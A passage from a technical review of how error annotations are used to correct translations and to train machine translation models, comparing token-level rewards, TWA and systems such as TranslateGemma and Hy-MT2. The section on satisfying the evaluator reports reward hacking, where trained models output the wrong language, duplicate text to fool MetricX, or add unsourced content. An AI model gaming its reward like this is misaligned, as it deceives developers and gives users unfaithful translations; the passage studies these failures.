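The judge and the people used different scales, so only their rankings of the methods can be compared. The judge scored revisions based on the annotations as high as those from a general request for DeepSeek and higher for Qwen, while people preferred the general request for both. The judge may favour translations that a model has revised by following an MQM-style list. Two models are too few to be sure, and the judge was a different LLM from either of them. But relying on the judge alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about whether the annotations helped.

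Post-editing can also happen to exploit a metric's weaknesses. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* describes a test called CoDrift, in which translations begin faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. CometKiwi, the main measure in the correction task, often gives such translations high scores, so it would not reliably penalize a post-editor for adding a plausible sentence that has no basis in the source.

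Human judgement is expensive, but a few hundred pairs of corrections could be enough for a useful comparison. The same post-editor would make both corrections in a pair, one with error annotations and one with a general request, and translators would judge them without knowing which is which. Human evaluations so far have compared Llama 2's corrections with uncorrected translations, and have tested newer models working from their own, mostly unconfirmed error lists. They have not tested annotations from an evaluator that marks errors about as well as an expert.

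## Whether error annotations help train a translation model

Correcting one translation doesn't stop the model from making the same mistake in the next, so developers can also use error annotations to train the translation model itself. A training program acts on every annotation it gets, including those a post-editor could ignore because they look wrong.

### Why one score is a weak signal

In reinforcement learning, a model translates a text, an evaluator gives the translation a reward, and the training program makes well-rewarded translations more likely. A popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model translate each text several times and compares the rewards within the group:

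advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the translation, and a negative one lowers it. *PAMT* (2026) shows that standard GRPO passes the final reward back unchanged to all earlier tokens, and proposes a more detailed reward.

Suppose the model translates the medicine sentence twice:

- "The doctor advised him to take the medicine immediately." (reward 75)
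- "The physician advised him to stop the medicine at once." (reward 100)

The program makes all nine words of the first translation less likely, though eight of them are fine. It makes all ten words of the second more likely, so "physician" and "at once" get as much credit as "stop". These mistakes average out over enough samples, because translations with "doctor" and "stop" will score well too. A single score can therefore work, but slowly, especially for long texts, where translations differ in many more places. A mark on "take" shows immediately which word is wrong.

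### A reward for every word

Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, took their marks from xCOMET. Training goes like this:

1. The model translates a source text.
2. xCOMET marks the error spans and their severities.
3. Each token gets a reward of 8 if it is correct, 4 if it is in a minor error, 2 in a major one and 1 in a critical one. All tokens in a span get the same reward.
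4. The program updates the model, and the cycle starts again.

In the first translation above, "take" gets 2 and the other eight words get 8 each. The simplest version of the update maximizes this sum, averaged over the sampled translations:

Σ R(t) × log p(y(t) | x, y(1), …, y(t−1))

Here x is the source, y(t) is the token at position t, R(t) is its reward, and p is the model's probability for that token given the preceding tokens. Even the incorrect "take" has a positive reward, but a correct verb in another sample has a larger one. The main experiments used a more elaborate algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which compares each reward with a predicted value. If the predicted value is 8, a reward of 2 pushes the word's probability down. PPO also limits how much a probability can change in one update.

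For a fair comparison, Ramos and colleagues also averaged the same xCOMET marks into one reward per translation. The table shows COMET scores for three models: NLLB (a dedicated translation model), Tower and Gemma 2.

| Model and test data | Ordinary fine-tuning | One reward per translation | One reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, English–German, 2018 | 87.2 | 87.1 | 88.3 |
| NLLB, German–English, 2018 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 87.9 |
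| NLLB, English–French, 2017 | 86.0 | 86.1 | 87.2 |
| NLLB, French–English, 2017 | 88.2 | 88.3 | 88.5 |
| NLLB, English–German, 2024 | 65.2 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| Tower, English–German, 2024 | 72.2 | 72.4 | 74.7 |
| Gemma 2, English–German, 2024 | 69.9 | 70.4 | 71.1 |

Token-level rewards did better in every row, by 0.2 to 2.3 points. COMET is closely related to xCOMET, but BLEU, which only counts word sequences shared with a human translation, also rose in six of the seven cases. Oddly, chrF, a similar measure based on characters, fell by more than six points for both French pairs while BLEU rose. Ramos and colleagues suggest that training favoured whole tokens over characters, but the two measures usually rise and fall together, so a calculation error is also possible.

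Professional translators saw less of a difference. Two of them scored 200 of the 2018 English–German texts from 0 to 100, and the averages were 61.5 for token-level rewards, 62.2 for a single xCOMET score per translation, and 59.4 for ordinary fine-tuning. On the same test set, COMET had scored the token-level version more than a point higher than the single-score version. In a second evaluation, on 200 texts from 2024, some of them much longer, Tower scored 82.6 with token-level rewards and 80.3 with a single reward. The advantage was clearest for long texts, where a single score should be least informative.

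### How much depends on the weights

The gain also depended on the numbers attached to each severity. Ramos and colleagues tried five sets on English–French, where ordinary fine-tuning had a COMET score of 86.0 and a BLEU score of 45.6:

| Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.2 | 46.6 |
| 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 86.0 | 45.7 |
| −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.9 | 45.9 |
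| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.9 | 45.4 |
| 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.2 | 41.5 |

Only the first set of weights clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning. The second, which uses MQM's own weights, brought almost no improvement, and the last made the model much worse. Ramos and colleagues think that gradual steps between the rewards keep training stable. The first set also reverses MQM's priorities, with the largest step between a correct word and a minor error and the smallest between a major and a critical error.

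The fourth set, which ignores severity, did worse than the first, but it also differs in having negative rewards and only one step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of severity. The algorithm also mattered, since token-level rewards beat a single reward on English–French by 1.1 COMET points with PPO but by only 0.2 with the simpler update. These early results show that marked spans can help, but not that they help under most reasonable settings.

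### Training on human marks

Reinforcement learning needs an automatic evaluator because people can't annotate every new translation while the model trains. Zhang and colleagues avoided the need for one with Training with Annotations (TWA), which uses existing human annotations of other systems' translations. They took about 59,000 translations from WMT's 2020 and 2021 data and treated the words in three ways.

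Words before the first error get the ordinary training loss, −log p, which makes them more likely. For a marked span, the loss is:

−w × log(1 − p(span))

The weight w follows MQM, so it is 5 for a major error such as "take". The probability of the span is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the model gives "take" a probability of 0.6, the loss is 4.6, and if the probability falls to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.5. In a longer span such as "the elapse of", making "elapse" unlikely is enough to make the whole span unlikely, so training doesn't have to lower the probabilities of "the" and "of".

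Correct words after the first error have no effect on training, though later errors still count. "The medicine immediately" is good English, but here it follows "take", which the improved model should no longer write.

The models were small, with about 600 million parameters. The table compares TWA with alternatives on WMT's 2023 data. Lower MetricX scores and higher COMET scores are better.

| Training | English–German, MetricX | English–German, COMET | Chinese–English, MetricX | Chinese–English, COMET |
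|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.20 | 0.429 | 4.94 | 0.066 |
| Fine-tuning on all the translations | 3.57 | 0.481 | 4.25 | 0.255 |
| TWA on the same translations | 2.94 | 0.507 | 4.09 | 0.277 |
| Fine-tuning on human references and error-free translations | 2.95 | 0.499 | 4.00 | 0.289 |
| Penalizing whole translations that contain errors, references added | 3.16 | 0.485 | 3.99 | 0.284 |
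| TWA, references added | 2.88 | 0.513 | 3.97 | 0.290 |

TWA clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning on the same translations. The method in the fifth row provides the best test of whether the location of errors matters, because it uses a similar penalty but applies it to the whole translation. TWA did much better than this method for English–German and about the same for Chinese–English. Zhang and colleagues also tried Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse translations, and used the total MQM penalties to form the pairs. For English–German, DPO did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, although it used more information.

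However, fine-tuning on the references and the error-free translations alone scored nearly as well as TWA. TWA's advantage was significant for English–German but not for Chinese–English.

Most of the English–German gain also came from ignoring text rather than penalizing it. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, ignoring the words marked as errors improved MetricX by 0.09. Penalizing them added a further 0.16, and ignoring the correct words after an error added another 0.38. For Chinese–English, this last step made no real difference. All three steps depend on error spans. No comparison removed the severity weights, so the effect of the weights is unknown.

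TWA is also an early result, and nobody evaluated its translations by hand. The original models were weaker on average than the systems whose translations they learned from. A current LLM would gain less from imitating the correct parts of translations from 2020, and might get worse.

### Later systems

*TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes the closest large-scale successor. The Google Translate research team trained Gemma 3 on translations, then applied reinforcement learning with several rewards. One reward came from a trained version of AutoMQM, which marked error spans, and another came from an evaluator that marked spans a native speaker wouldn't write. The team calculated token-level advantages from these marks and added them to the advantages from whole-translation scores such as MetricX.

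Combining token-level rewards with a score for the whole translation makes sense because an omission leaves no words to penalize. If a translation leaves out "immediately", token-level rewards may treat every remaining word as correct, but the overall score can still fall.

Professional translators compared the 27B version with the original Gemma 3 in ten language pairs. The MQM penalty fell in seven, for example from 4.7 to 3.1 for English–Marathi and from 5.2 to 4.2 for English–Swahili. It barely changed for the two pairs translating into German, and rose from 11.6 to 13.4 for Japanese–English. This is the broadest human evidence for a system trained on marked errors. But training also included new translation data and several other rewards, and the team reports no version trained without the token-level rewards, so the comparison doesn't show how much those rewards contributed.

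Tencent has gradually moved towards error annotations. Its first rewards, described in *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025), included xCOMET and scores from DeepSeek-V3 with a GEMBA-style prompt. In *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025), an LLM scored accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural appropriateness separately. In *Hy-MT2* (2026), an LLM lists the errors, and each translation starts with 100 points and loses 10 to 20 for a major error and 2 to 5 for a minor one. A fatal error, such as using the wrong language, reduces the score to 0.

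All three combine the results into one reward per translation, so Hy-MT2's evaluator marks errors but the training program doesn't use their location. A length penalty then discourages truncated or padded translations:

penalty = 0.5 × |reference length − translation length| / reference length, up to 0.5

A perfectly faithful translation still loses 0.1 on the final 0-to-1 scale if it is a fifth shorter than the reference, the same penalty as for a mild major error.

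Other researchers get token-level information without an error annotator. *MT-RewardTree* (2025) presents reward models that score individual tokens. *PAMT* rewards each step of a model's work by how much more predictable it makes the reference translation, and divides this reward among the step's tokens.

*StalePO* (2026) applies preference training at the token level, using earlier corrections by human post-editors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the results in seven MQM-style categories, and professional translators checked 2,000 English–Hindi segments. Both found the largest improvements in style and fluency and a small loss of accuracy, so training on human corrections evidently doesn't guarantee that a model preserves meaning.

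### Learning to satisfy the evaluator

A false error mark makes the model less likely to use a good wording. If an evaluator wrongly marks a phrase as a major error in one of ten samples, the phrase still gets an average reward of 7.4 with the weights of Ramos and colleagues, which does little harm. If the evaluator marks it every time, the phrase gets 2 and the model learns to avoid it. A missed error gets 8, the same as a correct word, so training doesn't make that error less likely.

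Such mistakes could be common. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro annotate their original model's translations. Professional annotators marked only 14% of the characters that Gemini marked, and Gemini marked 29% of the characters that they marked. Some of Gemini's unmatched marks were probably real errors that the annotators had overlooked, but Zhang and colleagues still cite this result as a reason to train on human annotations.

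Training can also make an evaluator less reliable through reward hacking. The translation model tries many translations and shifts towards those with high rewards, including those that the evaluator overrates.

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMAX3, an open multilingual model, with MetricX scores as the only reward, and the share of translations in the wrong language rose from 8% to 92%. In one example, a model asked for Chinese produced Korean, and xCOMET gave the result 97.9 out of 100. A much smaller model learned to write its translation twice. MetricX can also take a human reference as input, and it apparently treated the second copy as that reference.

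Liu and colleagues changed the reward to give the minimum score to any translation in the wrong language and to add points when the words of the source and the translation corresponded. The language check alone cut wrong-language output to 4%, but the translations were still too long. With both changes, people preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's in 42% of cases for Azerbaijani–Portuguese, with 34% ties, and in 51% for English–Kannada, with 39% ties.

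In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to translate video subtitles. Their reward model could tell GPT-4o's translations from those of the original, weaker model 99.5% of the time. The rewards kept rising during training, but by GPT-4o's scores the translations first improved and then got worse. The model had begun adding content that wasn't in the source. Li and colleagues responded by retraining the reward model on the translator's latest output in each round.

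These experiments used scores as rewards, not marked spans. But an error annotator can have the same blind spots as the LLMs that accepted Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian. Spans would make some failures easier to notice, but only if someone reads them during training to see what the evaluator is missing.

### Using the same metric for training and testing

If developers test a model with the same metric that served as its reward, reward hacking looks like progress. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) studied this problem without reinforcement learning in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. They had Tower produce 20 Chinese translations of each English text and used COMET to choose one. The chosen translations scored better than Tower's normal output on COMET (88.4 versus 87.2), xCOMET and MetricX, but worse on BLEU (40.2 versus 44.5). Testing with a different metric is therefore not enough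 if that metric is closely related to the one used as the reward. COMET also overrated the translations chosen with its scores, compared with human ratings.

Choosing translations with an evaluator that lists errors can also improve that evaluator's score while other metrics get worse. When Pombal and colleagues used InstructScore, one such evaluator, to choose Chinese–English translations, its penalty improved from 6.1 to 4.9, but COMET fell from 81.6 to 81.0 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.2.

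Several of the training results are harder to interpret because the metric used to test the model was not independent of its training. The version of MetricX in the TWA study had been trained on the same WMT annotations as TWA. COMET had not, and it also gave TWA better scores for English–German. TranslateGemma was trained with MetricX as a reward and then tested with it. MetricX showed improvements in all 55 language pairs, including a 27% lower error score for English–German, but the human evaluation found no improvement for that pair. The two evaluations used different texts, but the contrast is a good reason not to rely on MetricX alone.

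Hy-MT2 shows a similar pattern. On WMT's 2025 data, the 7B version gained 6.3 points over its predecessor on GEMBA, an LLM-based score, but only 2.3 on xCOMET and 2.4 on CometKiwi. Of the three, GEMBA is most like the model's new reward, which comes from an LLM that looks for errors. The translations may have improved as much as the GEMBA score indicates, but only human evaluation could confirm it.

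### Whether categories add anything

None of these studies shows that error categories improve training. xCOMET doesn't supply categories. TWA and TranslateGemma use MQM's weights, which depend on category only in special cases such as punctuation. Hy-MT2's evaluator checks for errors in terminology, accuracy, linguistic conventions, style and instruction following, but its deductions depend on severity. Having the categories may help it find errors, but Tencent didn't compare it with an evaluator that lacked them.

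Wang and colleagues note that researchers who train evaluators often leave out error categories because the scores they train on depend only on severity. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) has a model name the type of error, but it trains an evaluator rather than a translation model.

A direct test would be to train the same translation model on the same marked spans three times, with equal weights, with weights based on severity, and with weights based on both severity and category. Professional translators would then compare the resulting translations. Categories could plausibly help where training improves style but makes translations less accurate, as in *StalePO*, because developers could give accuracy errors a larger penalty.

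So far, categories have been more useful for finding out, after training, what went wrong. When TranslateGemma got worse at Japanese–English, the human annotators' labels showed that it was mistranslating names, while its other types of error had become less of a problem.
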